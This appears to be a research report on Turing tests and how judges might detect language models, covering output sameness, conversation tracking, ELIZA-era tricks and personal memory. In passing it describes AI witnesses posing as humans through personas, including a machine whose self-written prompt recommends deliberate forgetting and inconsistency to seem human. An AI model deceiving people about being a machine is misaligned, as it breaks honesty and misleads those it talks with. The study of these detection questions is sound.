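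Holtzman and colleagues blame the long tail of unlikely tokens, which together come up fairly often. If a model drew an unsuitable word just 1% of the time, a 200-word passage would have an 87% chance of containing at least one, and the rest of the text would have to continue from that mistake. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%.

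Current models are far more coherent than GPT-2, but raising the temperature remains a crude way to make their text more novel. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Peeperkorn and colleagues in which higher temperature was only weakly related to how novel readers found a text, and more strongly related to incoherence.

Human writing falls between always choosing the most likely word and choosing words at random. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely single sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but seeing it would be astonishing, because a normal run has about 40 tails. The paper proposes that natural text is similar, in that each word is about as surprising as one would expect at that point. A witness who always gave the most likely reply would be like the run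 of 100 heads. To sound like a person, a program therefore needs to use some unlikely words, and the hard part is putting them in suitable places.

### Variety in one conversation and across many

A language model could be varied within each conversation and still repeat itself from one conversation to the next. A judge who sees only one conversation would miss this, just as someone who sees a comedian's show once wouldn't notice that the ad-libs are the same every night.

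Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of repetition in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests, based on what real users had asked chatbots, and collected 50 answers to each request. The main paper covers 25 models. They measured the similarity of answers using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. Identical texts score 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, starting with "Empower Your Journey".

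*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) finds this evidence weaker than it looks. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ, so comparing them with unrelated answers overstates how alike their ideas are. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after this correction.

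Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each metaphor about time compared it to. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 new model answers, and in 90.2% of 2,150 that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. However, "time" was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team had human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few online but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

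Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, do compare models with humans, though on different tasks. They gave three creativity tests to 102 people and seven models from different developers. Participants had to suggest creative uses for everyday objects, write a chain of words in which each suggests the next, and list ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. The table gives the average distance between different participants' answers, so a higher figure means more variety.

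| Test | Between models | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Creative uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as the people's, but they varied less from model to model than the people's did from person to person. This gap shrank but did not disappear when Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses, which removes differences in phrasing (0.708 for models against 0.850 for people). Telling the models to be as novel and bold as possible raised their variety on the first test to 0.576, still well below the human figure. This is fairly good evidence that a group of models is less varied than a group of people, at least for models from around 2024 on tasks of this kind.

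*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found a similar gap on an ordinary survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The average similarity was 0.535 among model answers and 0.347 among human ones. Some of that gap may come from length, because longer answers that cover more themes tend to overlap more. The typical model answer had 31 words and covered four themes, while the typical human answer had 12 words and covered one.

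### Whether the sameness is growing, and where it comes from

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 to see whether models are converging. On the creative-uses test, the average distance between models from different providers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

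Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared models on 25 measures instead of one. Between 2024 and 2026, models from five families became more similar in overall meaning, as Patel and colleagues would predict. But the distance between models grew on 14 of the 21 measures where it changed significantly. Each model's own answers also became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed. Opening and closing phrases most clearly distinguished one model from another.

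For a judge, how much a model's answers resemble each other matters more than how much they resemble those of other models. A judge who knows how a model usually begins and ends its answers can use those habits to recognize it, and Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that such cues are getting stronger. But the same cue may not help with a different model, and a persona prompt may remove it.

The sameness seems to come mostly from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) found that base models, which have learned only to predict text, continued Reddit conversations in considerably more varied ways than models with further training. Part of that further training uses people's ratings of answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work in which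 raters tended to prefer the answer to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both answers were equally correct. If developers reward such answers, unusual ones become rarer. Sameness is common but not inevitable, since the same paper found that further training can also leave a model too varied, depending on the model and the data.

Prompts can reduce this repetition somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. Giving a model a character to play does not always prevent repetition either. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), models introduced themselves as many different people. With names and numbers masked, 13.6% of one small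 Qwen model's introductions had the same opening sentence, while another model, HER-32B, opened 93% of its introductions differently.

### Why one judge cannot see it

A judge in a Turing test has one conversation with each witness, so the judge sees only one sample of what that witness might say. Suppose a machine would compare time to a river in 80% of conversations and people would do so in 30% (both figures are invented). A judge who knows these rates and hears the comparison can infer that the witness is probably a machine, with odds of 8 to 3. Without the rates, the judge can't draw that inference from a single good metaphor.

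The difference would be obvious if someone put the same question to the machine in ten fresh conversations and to ten different people. The chance of at least eight answers mentioning a river would be 68% for the machine and less than 0.2% for the people. The test needs ten different people because one person asked ten times would probably repeat an answer too. Repeated answers therefore reveal a machine only when its conversations are supposed to come from separate people. Someone running a survey or investigating a network of suspicious accounts could notice such repetition.

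The usual design of a Turing test gives judges almost no chance to ask the same system the same question in separate conversations. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, each judge met four machine witnesses, each from a different group, so no judge met the same model with the same prompt twice. Repeating a question within one conversation doesn't help, because the model's earlier answer is part of the text it continues from, so it can easily give a different one.

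A judge can learn beforehand which answers a model gives most often. Patel and colleagues mention an earlier study of the test that asks for unrelated words, in which "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of the models' lists. A judge who knew this could ask both witnesses for ten unrelated words and check for "ocean". Whether this would work depends on how often people also write "ocean" and whether the persona changes the model's list. It would also stop working once designers heard about it and told their model to leave the word out.

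### Humour and initiative

A joke nearly fits the definition of spontaneity, since a punchline must be unexpected yet follow from the set-up. The Stanford psychologists Santoro and Monin also listed a sense of humour among distinctively human attributes. But recent Turing tests offer little direct evidence about humour. Jones and Bergen do not single it out as an especially effective or ineffective strategy, and a count of judges' strategies couldn't show whether a witness was funny.

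One judge took ELIZA for a human because "they were sarcastic". ELIZA cannot intend sarcasm, so the judge must have read it into the replies. In this case, at least, Turing's imaginary critic seems to have been right that the creative act was the reader's. Humour may therefore be a poor cue even when a judge notices it, because a blunt or slightly wrong reply can pass for dry wit. And if a language model told every judge the same good joke, no single judge would know it was repeated.

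The evidence on initiative is also indirect, because the tests leave little room for it. In Jones and Bergen's games, the judge always wrote first and each participant could send only one message at a time. A witness could add a question or a new topic to a reply, but couldn't send three messages in a row when something came to mind. The Finnish test was stricter, since the judge asked questions and the two witnesses answered them. Neither format shows what a machine would do if a conversation went quiet.

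Some judges paid attention to who was leading the conversation. One noticed that a witness "always asks question back", though it is unclear whether the judge considered this habit human or mechanical. Asking a question back is the easiest kind of initiative, since it suits almost any topic and requires no idea of one's own. A witness who suddenly complains about a flatmate shows more initiative and is harder to predict.

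GPT-4.5 won most of its games while playing an uninterested teenager, whose very short replies left hardly any room to volunteer anything. This suggests that judges don't require much initiative, though the persona also explains why a witness would never change the subject. A machine playing a talkative character would have to come up with new topics, and these games don't show how well it would do.

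### Odd and nonsensical remarks

Some judges tested for spontaneity by typing something strange, such as random keystrokes, and these judges were among the most accurate in Jones and Bergen's study. Most people who receive "fjdksl purple" from a stranger have no ready-made reply. They may laugh, ask whether a cat is on the keyboard, type nonsense back or ignore it. An assistant with no persona is likely to say it didn't understand and offer to help. Jones and Bergen suggest that such messages may work because they are unlike normal conversation, so a model has fewer examples to draw on.

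If that is the reason, the probe detects a lack of practice with strange messages more than a lack of spontaneity. It may also detect politeness. A model that patiently asks for clarification has replied appropriately, but its manner reveals that it is a model, and a prompt can change that manner. A natural human response to nonsense would be "what" or "lol ok", both well within the persona's five-word limit.

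Jones and Bergen's success rate also combines games against very different machines. ELIZA gives stock replies to input that matches none of its rules, so nonsense exposes it especially well. The same message may be much less effective against GPT-4.5 with a persona. Judges used the strategy too rarely for a breakdown by machine to be very precise.

A better test would send the same few strange messages to many people and to many fresh copies of a model, with and without a persona. Researchers could then compare the range of reactions as well as the individual replies. If the copies all reacted in the same few ways and the people didn't, that would be a real difference in spontaneity, but a judge who saw only one reply, such as "lol what", still couldn't tell whether a person or a model wrote it.

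## Keeping track of the conversation

Context tracking means using what both sides have said so far to understand the latest message and choose a reply. A witness who has lost track of the conversation can make a fitting spontaneous remark only by luck. Programs were bad at context tracking for decades, and the people who entered them in contests found clever ways to hide this. Language models are much better at it, though they still make some odd mistakes in long conversations.

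### What a witness has to keep track of

Suppose a witness tells the judge that her sister Ana is visiting from Porto on Friday. The judge can then test several of the witness's abilities.

| Ability | What the witness has to do | A possible probe |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving references | Work out what words like "she" and "there" stand for, and fill in what a short question leaves out | "Does she like it there?" |
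| Staying relevant | Reply to the point the conversation has reached | "Mine never visits" |
| Remembering earlier turns | Recall what either side said some time ago | "Who did you say was coming?" |
| Noticing contradiction | Spot a statement that conflicts with an earlier one | "So you'll be alone all weekend?" |
| Repairing misunderstanding | Realise that one side has misread the other, and put it right | "No, I meant the football team" |

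A witness can have some of these abilities without the others. She might recall Ana's name and still agree that she will be alone all weekend. Repair is probably the most demanding, because the witness has to notice that something has gone wrong before she can fix it. Repair also maintains common ground, for example when the judge means the football team and the witness means the city, but both think they are discussing the same thing.

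### Descartes and the number of possible conversations

In his *Discourse on the Method* of 1637, the French philosopher René Descartes asked how anyone could tell a machine built to look like a human from a real human. He allowed that the machine might speak, and even react to touch by asking what you want or crying out that you are hurting it, depending on where you touched it. But he thought it could never arrange words in different ways to respond to the meaning of whatever people said in its presence, as even the dullest person can. Turing may have had this in mind when he wrote his 1950 paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* mentions archival evidence, which Abramson presented in 2011, that Turing knew of Descartes's language test at the time.

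Descartes argued that reason is a "universal instrument", useful in every situation, while a machine needs a particular arrangement of its parts for each thing it does. No real machine could have enough arrangements for all the situations of life. For conversation, this becomes an argument about numbers. Suppose a speaker can say any of n things at each point. If the right reply depends on the last k messages, a machine that stores its replies needs

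$$n^k$$

of them. With n = 1,000, a machine that looks only at the latest message needs a thousand replies, and one that looks at the last two needs a million. Half of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games ran to eight messages or more, and for eight messages the figure is 10²⁴. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a stored reply for every possible conversation, as an objection to treating good conversation as proof of intelligence. Nobody could build one.

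A programmer can avoid this explosion by keeping k small, which means ignoring most of the conversation, as ELIZA's programmer did. The other way is to find a general procedure that calculates a reply from everything said so far, as language models do, so that the machine doesn't need a stored reply for each case. Descartes seems not to have considered that a machine might have such a procedure.

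### How ELIZA answers

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known script imitates a psychotherapist who turns patients' statements back into questions. The program looks for keywords in the user's message and picks the one with the highest rank. It then compares the message with a pattern for that keyword, cuts out a piece, swaps words like "my" and "your", and puts the piece into a ready-made reply. If it finds no keyword, it normally gives a stock remark. Here is a much simplified set of rules of this kind, ranked from top to bottom:

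| Keyword | What the program does with the message | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| sister, brother, mother, father | Ignores the rest | "Tell me more about your family." |
| I am | Keeps the words after "I am" | "How long have you been …?" |
| what, who, when | Ignores the rest | "Why do you ask?" |
| none of these | Ignores the message | "Please go on." |

If a user types "I am worried about my exam", the program keeps the last four words, changes "my" to "your", and asks "How long have you been worried about your exam?", which sounds attentive. If the user then answers "Since Tuesday", the program finds no keyword and replies "Please go on", and the conversation still makes sense.

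Then the user types "My sister failed it twice", meaning that the exam is hard. The program matches the word "sister" and responds with a request to hear more about the family. It can't connect "it" with the exam, and the conversation is no longer about the exam. If the user tests it by asking "What did I say I was worried about?", the word "what" triggers the reply "Why do you ask?" That reply could seem plausible from a therapist once, but these rules produce it again if the user repeats the question.

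Weizenbaum gave ELIZA a little memory. The program could save a phrase that began with "my" and bring it back when a later message had no keyword, for example by asking whether that had anything to do with the fact that "your sister failed it twice". The program brings up the sister at that moment only because no keyword matched, but it can look like a thoughtful return to something important. ELIZA's role as a therapist also helps, since a therapist can answer questions with questions and needn't show any knowledge of the world.

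### How contest programs hid the weakness

The Loebner Prize gave programmers a reason to look for other roles of this kind. In a 1994 article, Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist, described the first contest, held in 1991. Each program and each human witness had a single topic, and under the rules, judges were to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". The winner, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, had "whimsical conversation" as its topic, and five of the ten judges took it for a human.

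Shieber objected that whimsical conversation is more a style than a topic. A whimsical speaker may change the subject at any moment, so a judge cannot easily tell a joke from a failure to follow the conversation. The rule against trickery probably made this worse by discouraging judges from returning to earlier subjects to check what a witness remembered.

Later programs could follow a conversation to a limited extent. *Cooperation in Online Conversations* (Jacquet, Baratgin and Jamet, 2019) gives an example from A.L.I.C.E., which won the prize three times between 2000 and 2004. If it asks how many children the user has and the user says "I have two", it asks for their names. It also asks for names if the two are computers, not children. By 2007, the contest's sponsor was screening entries with questions, some of them about earlier parts of the same conversation.

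Rudeness also hides a program's lack of memory. In 1989 Mark Humphrys, then a student at University College Dublin, left an ELIZA-style program called MGonz to answer messages sent to his computer account. It insulted people and demanded that they say something interesting, and a stranger at an American university argued with it for about an hour and a half. Nobody had warned the stranger that a program might be replying, so this wasn't a Turing test. People who don't suspect a machine often find a human explanation for strange behaviour. Jacquet and colleagues describe a study by Ayse Saygin and Ilyas Cicekli in which one participant asked, "Are some of these people mentally ill?" after reading conversations without knowing that programs had taken part in them.

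In *The Most Human Human* (2011), the American writer Brian Christian argues that MGonz succeeded because an exchange of insults is "stateless". Each remark responds only to the one before it (k = 1 in the formula above), so neither side has to remember how the quarrel began.

Christian served as a human witness in the 2009 Loebner contest, where the organisers advised him to just be himself. He thought this was poor advice, because people who talk without thinking exchange stock remarks that a program can produce as well. He tried to have conversations that depended on what the judge had actually said, and won the award for the most convincing human. If he was right, a judge who makes small talk learns little about whether the witness is following the conversation, since "Good, you?" fits almost any opening. Small talk was the judges' most common strategy in Jones and Bergen's study.

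### Relevance and quantity as cues

Jacquet and colleagues tested how judges react when a witness loses the thread. They used an account of conversation by the British philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that speakers cooperate and expect each other to follow certain maxims:

- Quality: say what you believe to be true and have evidence for.
- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation needs, and no more.
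- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

When someone seems to break a maxim, listeners usually look for a reason. If someone asks where Marc lives and a friend answers "Somewhere on Earth", the listener may conclude that the friend doesn't know or doesn't care.

Each of the experiment's 86 participants chatted with two partners called Andrew and then said which was the AI. The same psychology student played both partners. He talked normally as one and, as the other, broke a single maxim as often as possible. To break Relation, he had to ignore everything in earlier messages. For example, he asked a participant about children, and when the participant said that he had three, the student replied "Cool" and asked what the participant liked to do. To break Quantity, he gave too little information, such as answering "Maybe" when asked whether he had pets. To break Manner,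 he swapped the order of his clauses.

Participants picked the rule-bound partner as the AI in 20 of 27 cases (74%) when he broke Relation, 18 of 29 (62%) when he broke Manner and 17 of 30 (57%) when he broke Quantity. Only the result for Relation is significantly above 50%. That result took only about four irrelevant replies per conversation, whereas the student gave about nine uninformative ones. Participants also took almost nine seconds longer to answer an irrelevant message than an ordinary one, after adjusting for length, which suggests that they struggled to make sense of it. The groups were small, however, and the difference between 74% and 57% could be due to chance.

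Saygin and Cicekli's study, as Jacquet and colleagues describe it, found that witnesses who break the maxim of Quantity by giving too little information seem bored or rude, which is quite human, while those who give too much seem mechanical. This helps to explain why a persona with replies under five words works so well. An assistant that answers a casual question with three tidy sentences is giving too much information, which judges associate with machines.

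A person played the machine in this experiment, so it shows what judges conclude from an irrelevant reply but not whether a current language model would give one.

### What a language model has in front of it

Each time a language model has to reply, the surrounding program gives it the whole conversation again, so it doesn't need to pick out a keyword and forget the rest. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the input as all the user's messages so far, including the latest, and all the model's earlier replies. When a model acting as the witness in a Turing test writes its fifth reply, its input therefore contains the judge's five messages, its own four replies and the prompt. If the judge asks "Does she like it there?", both Ana and Porto are in that input. Training also prepares the model to make such links, because predicting the next word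 of a text often depends on who "she" is.

Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can take in at once, so the program has to drop or summarise the oldest part of a very long conversation. This hardly matters in a Turing test. Eight messages of 300 characters come to 2,400 characters, or several hundred tokens, while many current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens.

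So a model that loses track of the conversation in a test of this length has failed to use text it could read. *A Survey of LLM Alignment* (2025) lists such failures, including not linking a message to earlier ones and not filling in words a user left out.

### Getting lost in long tasks

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that models lose track of a conversation. The researchers took tasks that a user would normally set in one message, cut the message into pieces, and had another language model play a user who reveals at most one piece per turn. One task asks how long Jay needs to make his snowballs. The user mentions that Jay makes 20 an hour, then that he wants 60, and finally that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours. The correct answer is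 five, because eight snowballs melt every hour.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising documents. They ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations, including those in which the model received everything in one message. On average, models scored 39% lower when they received the task one piece at a time than when they received the complete message. The new wording explains little of this drop, because models kept 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces together as a list. The scoring was also generous, because a model could answer after every piece and received credit for its best attempt, as the researchers point out in the published version (2026).

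The researchers ran each task ten times, so they could measure a model's best performance separately from its consistency. They define aptitude as the 90th-percentile score across the runs, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting up the task reduced aptitude by 16% on average but more than doubled unreliability, so a model that solved the snowball problem in one run might fail it in the next.

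Laban and colleagues trace much of this to models answering too early. A model that doesn't yet have all the facts fills the gaps with guesses, which become part of the conversation it reads at the next turn. It may keep building on them even after the user supplies the real facts. Long replies make this worse because they contain more guesses. Models also relied more on the first and last turns than on those in between.

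Repeating the facts helps only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% when it received all the facts in one message and 59% when they were spread over several turns. When the user restated all the facts in a final message, it scored 77%.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models can do these tasks, but that the user and the model have failed to agree on what the user wants. They report that a method aimed at this mismatch considerably reduces the losses. The models' best runs were nearly as good as before, which gives their argument some support. But keeping track of a conversation includes noticing that one has misunderstood, or that a question is still incomplete. A person helping Jay could ask, before answering, whether there was anything else to know.

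### Results for newer models

Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. Laban suspected that real users would cause larger drops because they change their minds.

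Chen and colleagues tested this with eight models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4. In one of their examples, a user buying four bags suggests buying two instead, then either confirms the change or drops the idea. If the user drops it, the model should still calculate the price of four bags. The table gives average accuracy over 414 tasks.

| How the model received the task | Accuracy |
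|---|---|
| In one message | 91.7% |
| Over several turns | 55.4% |
| Over several turns, with two clarifying questions that change nothing | 51.0% |
| Over several turns, with a change that the user accepts | 49.9% |
| Over several turns, with a change that the user rejects | 47.4% |

Rejected ideas lowered accuracy the most. Chen and colleagues found that models often treated something as still in force because the user had mentioned it. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points even when the proposal and its rejection were in a single message, so the length of the conversation isn't the only cause.

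The way the database tasks were split or scored may account for part of the overall drop. Seven of the eight models scored between 85% and 100% on these tasks with a single message, but between 36% and 43% when the task came over several turns. Such different models are unlikely to have all failed at the same rate by coincidence. On programming tasks, by contrast, the GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 models stayed at 85% or higher in every version.

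Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, found similarly mixed results. Their simulated users twice revealed new facts, twice revised old ones and twice switched to related tasks. GPT-5.5's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 99% to 80.5%. On a set of real programming problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 86% to 84%, while three other models fell to zero. At least one of those, GPT-5.1, often ran out of allowed actions before finishing, so its zero is weak evidence of how well it followed the user.

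The drop also appears with questions from real people. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses patients' medical questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the follow-up, though the follow-up questions may simply have been harder. Getting lost doesn't seem to be inevitable. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering, and at least one kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

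### Whether judges can still use it

These failures appear in tasks where every detail has to fit into one correct answer, which casual conversation rarely requires. If a judge mentions a dog, a job and a headache over ten minutes, the witness can make one sensible remark about each and never has to combine them. A persona with very short replies also leaves the model little room to make guesses that could lead to mistakes later. This may be why the models did so well even in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games.

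A judge who knows this research could suggest meeting at six, propose seven, change back to six, mention a 20-minute walk some messages later, and then ask when to leave. A model that confuses what the judge mentioned with what the judge decided will say 6:40 instead of 5:40. But the studies compare each model with its own performance on a single message, so they don't show how many people would also say 6:40, or would reply "wait, is it six or seven?" Without that figure, nobody can calculate how much more likely a model is than a person to answer wrongly. A stranger chatting for course credit might easily do worse than the model.

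In Segersven and Henttonen's test, only 6 of the 36 Finnish judges ever based a verdict on consistency with earlier parts of the conversation. Doing so did not help them, but they did it in only nine exchanges, which is far too few to show whether the approach works.

The prompt that the machine in that test wrote for itself also allowed it to forget things and recommended occasional inconsistencies. It may therefore have encouraged any small contradiction that a judge caught. Such a lapse could even help the machine if the judge thinks that only people forget things.

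Judges may therefore now be able to identify a machine by its flawless tracking. The model's instructions to itself also included a warning against understanding everything too quickly and perfectly, evidently for this reason. Saygin and Cicekli's finding that too much information seems mechanical also supports this possibility. A judge who sends four questions in one message might expect a person to answer the two interesting ones and an assistant to answer all four in order.

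Suppose that 80% of people and 95% of machines can say what the judge's second message was about (these figures are invented). A correct answer is then very weak evidence for a machine, since people are 0.84 times as likely as machines to give one, while a wrong answer is fairly strong evidence for a human, since people are 4 times as likely to give one. With ELIZA, a correct answer would have suggested a human and a wrong one a machine. The cue would be easy to remove, because a prompt that made the model fail 20% of the time would bring both ratios to 1. It may also be absent from the usual test, where earlier messages normally stay on the screen and a human witness who has forgotten something can scroll up and reread it.

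## Personal memory and a consistent self

Autobiographical memory is memory of one's own life, such as who one shared a bedroom with or how one lost a first job. A witness can use the chat alone to recall what the judge said five minutes ago, but needs to draw on something outside it to talk about her childhood. Language models never had a childhood, so asking about personal memories looks like a promising way to detect them.

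### What a judge can test

Suppose a witness says he grew up above a bakery in Leeds with two older sisters. The judge may be trying to find out any of these things:

- Is it a true memory? He lived there and is recalling it.
- Is it a consistent story? Its parts fit together, and he sticks to it.
- Does it match something the judge already knows or can look up?

A witness's account can be sincere, accurate or consistent without being all three. People sincerely remember things that never happened, and honest people contradict themselves about dates. A false story can also be consistent. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes romance scams in which several workers often maintain one invented persona by following scripts, so the victim may hear a coherent but invented life story.

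In a short text chat with a stranger, a judge can test only whether the stranger's personal memories are consistent. If the stranger mentions sisters and a bakery from a childhood in Leeds, the judge cannot check that either existed. If software describes an invented childhood in the same words a person would use for a real one, the judge cannot tell them apart. Asking what the bakery stairs smelled like at five in the morning gives the judge more details to compare with each other, but no way to check them outside the chat. The judge could ask about Leeds, but that tests knowledge of the city, which people can have without growing up there.

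A language model can stay consistent within one chat fairly easily. A persona prompt may supply a few facts, and the model makes up the rest when the judge asks. The input for each reply includes the earlier conversation, so the model can keep new answers consistent with previous ones.

A judge could test a witness's consistency better by asking the same question, such as what his first job was, in two separate chats. A model starts the second chat with its prompt but no record of the first, so a job in a bakery might become a job on a farm. It may change such facts even if it repeats its favourite metaphors in both chats. The usual Turing test has only one chat, though, and a developer can prevent these contradictions by writing a longer life story into the prompt.

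### One question, three judges

Suppose the witness has to be a particular person, Nora. The machine imitating her has access to her age, job and home town. Three judges each ask, "What was your worst holiday?" Nora usually tells people about a camping trip to Wales when she was nine. Her father forgot the tent poles, and the family slept in the car.

One judge is a stranger. Another is a colleague who has heard the story over lunch, and the third is Nora's brother, who was in the car. All the figures here are invented:

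| Judge | Answer that fits what the judge knows | Nora gives one | Machine gives one | Likelihood ratio | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Any believable bad holiday | 95% | 95% | 1 | 50% |
| Colleague | The story about the tent poles | 60% | 2% | 30 | 79% |
| Brother | Any bad holiday he also remembers | 90% | 0.5% | 180 | 95% |

The accuracy column assumes that Nora and the machine are equally likely to be the witness. Nora may type exactly the same answer to all three judges, but it helps her brother a great deal in telling her from the machine and doesn't help the stranger at all. The question is useful to a judge who shares a history with Nora because a machine that doesn't know that history will rarely guess the answer.

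Some wrong answers are also stronger evidence than others. If the colleague hears about a different holiday, the odds are only about 5 to 2 that the machine is answering, since Nora has had other bad holidays. If her brother doesn't recognise the holiday at all, the odds rise to about 10 to 1.

These advantages depend on what the machine has read. If Nora posted the story online and the machine now tells it half the time, the colleague's ratio falls from 30 to 1.2. Her brother can ask about something nobody wrote down, such as what they ate in the car. But siblings often remember such things differently, so he might mistake the machine's wrong guess for an ordinary difference in memory.

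The brother also loses his advantage if the witness doesn't have to be Nora. In a standard Turing test the machine can pretend to be anyone, including an invented stranger with whom the brother shares no memories. Shared history therefore mainly helps people detect an imposter posing as someone they know.

Sharing common ground with a fellow student didn't stop most students in Jones and Bergen's study from picking GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human instead. But the researchers had given the models the current list of psychology courses, which supplied some of that common ground. A course list is easy to include in a prompt, while the details of a family holiday may not be written down anywhere. Jones and Bergen leave open how much common ground protects judges from being fooled.

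### Kapor's bet

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Kapor could imagine a computer winning a television quiz, which takes stored facts, but he thought one could not get through long questioning about human life. He gave his reasons in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002).

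The bet requires long interviews. Under the rules in Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), three judges each question four candidates by text, spending two hours with each one. One candidate is a computer, and the others are people the judges don't know. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the three people. Even a person in the computer's place would meet this ranking requirement only somewhat more than half the time, because only two of four candidates can be in the top half, though ties count in the candidate's favour.

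All candidates, human or software, may invent their histories. A judge who catches a candidate lying about their childhood therefore learns very little, and can only check whether the story is consistent.

Kapor's argument starts from the fact that computers have no human body, sense organs, feelings or awareness, and so cannot have human experiences. Kurzweil replied in *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”* (2002) that future machines would have bodies, real or virtual. Language models have since passed short tests without bodies of either kind. Even if a model has never been homesick, this may not show, because people also write convincingly about things they haven't lived through. Stephen Crane was born after the American Civil War and had never seen a battle when he wrote *The Red Badge of Courage*. A model has far more to draw on than Crane did, since its training text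 includes accounts of homesickness by a vast number of people.

Kapor also holds that such experiences are the basis of memory and identity, so a computer without them has no self to talk about. This may well be true of people, but a witness in a text chat needs only a story about a self, and models can construct one from the many autobiographies, diaries and forum posts in their training data. Kurzweil, who bet on the machine, also took this difficulty seriously. He argued that an invented history is harder to defend than a real one, even for people, so a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass. He seems to have overestimated the difficulty, at least for short chats, because most judges barely test the story and the model can refer back to everything it has told them.

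Kurzweil found Kapor's point about tacit knowledge the most compelling. Kapor argued that people learn mainly from experience, and that most of what they know about physical sensations and emotions has never been written down. A machine that learns by reading books would therefore never acquire this knowledge. Kurzweil answered that machines could also learn by talking with people and by observing human interaction on the web. That was a good guess about training data, since language models learn from a great deal of ordinary online conversation as well as books.

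Kapor's argument has a further problem. The human witness also has to answer in text, so only knowledge that can be put into words can help convince a judge, and somebody else has probably written something similar. Kapor's best reply might be that people can answer questions nobody has asked before. Someone who wore mittens as a child can say whether they were harder to take off wet or dry, even if no text discusses it. The test would then depend on how well a model can work out new answers from the accounts it was trained on, and two hours would give a judge time to try many such questions.

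The argument's last step is that a "smart judge bent on exposing" the computer will succeed by asking about experiences of this kind. The existing tests don't settle whether such a judge would succeed. Jones and Bergen's judges had at most 15 minutes and got no reward for being right.

The bet still appears to be open, as its page on the Long Bets site, *Bet 1*, listed no winner in April 2026. Wins under other rules don't count. Kurzweil declined to claim victory after the Eugene Goostman chatbot's supposed success, and *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reported that he found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims. In September 2025, 524 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave a combined estimate of 85% that a machine would pass in time.

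### Personal answers as evidence

Questions about human experience were among the least effective in Jones and Bergen's games, the opposite of what we would expect if Kapor were right about ordinary judges in short conversations. Finnish judges who relied on signs of a personal self did slightly better than chance, with an identification ratio of 0.14.

Judges who used personal details as evidence tended to be less confident at the end. The link was fairly strong (a standardised coefficient of −0.49, p = .003), but the sample included only 36 judges. Judges may find a life story less conclusive than a slang word. Those who were already unsure may also have turned to personal details because nothing else had helped.

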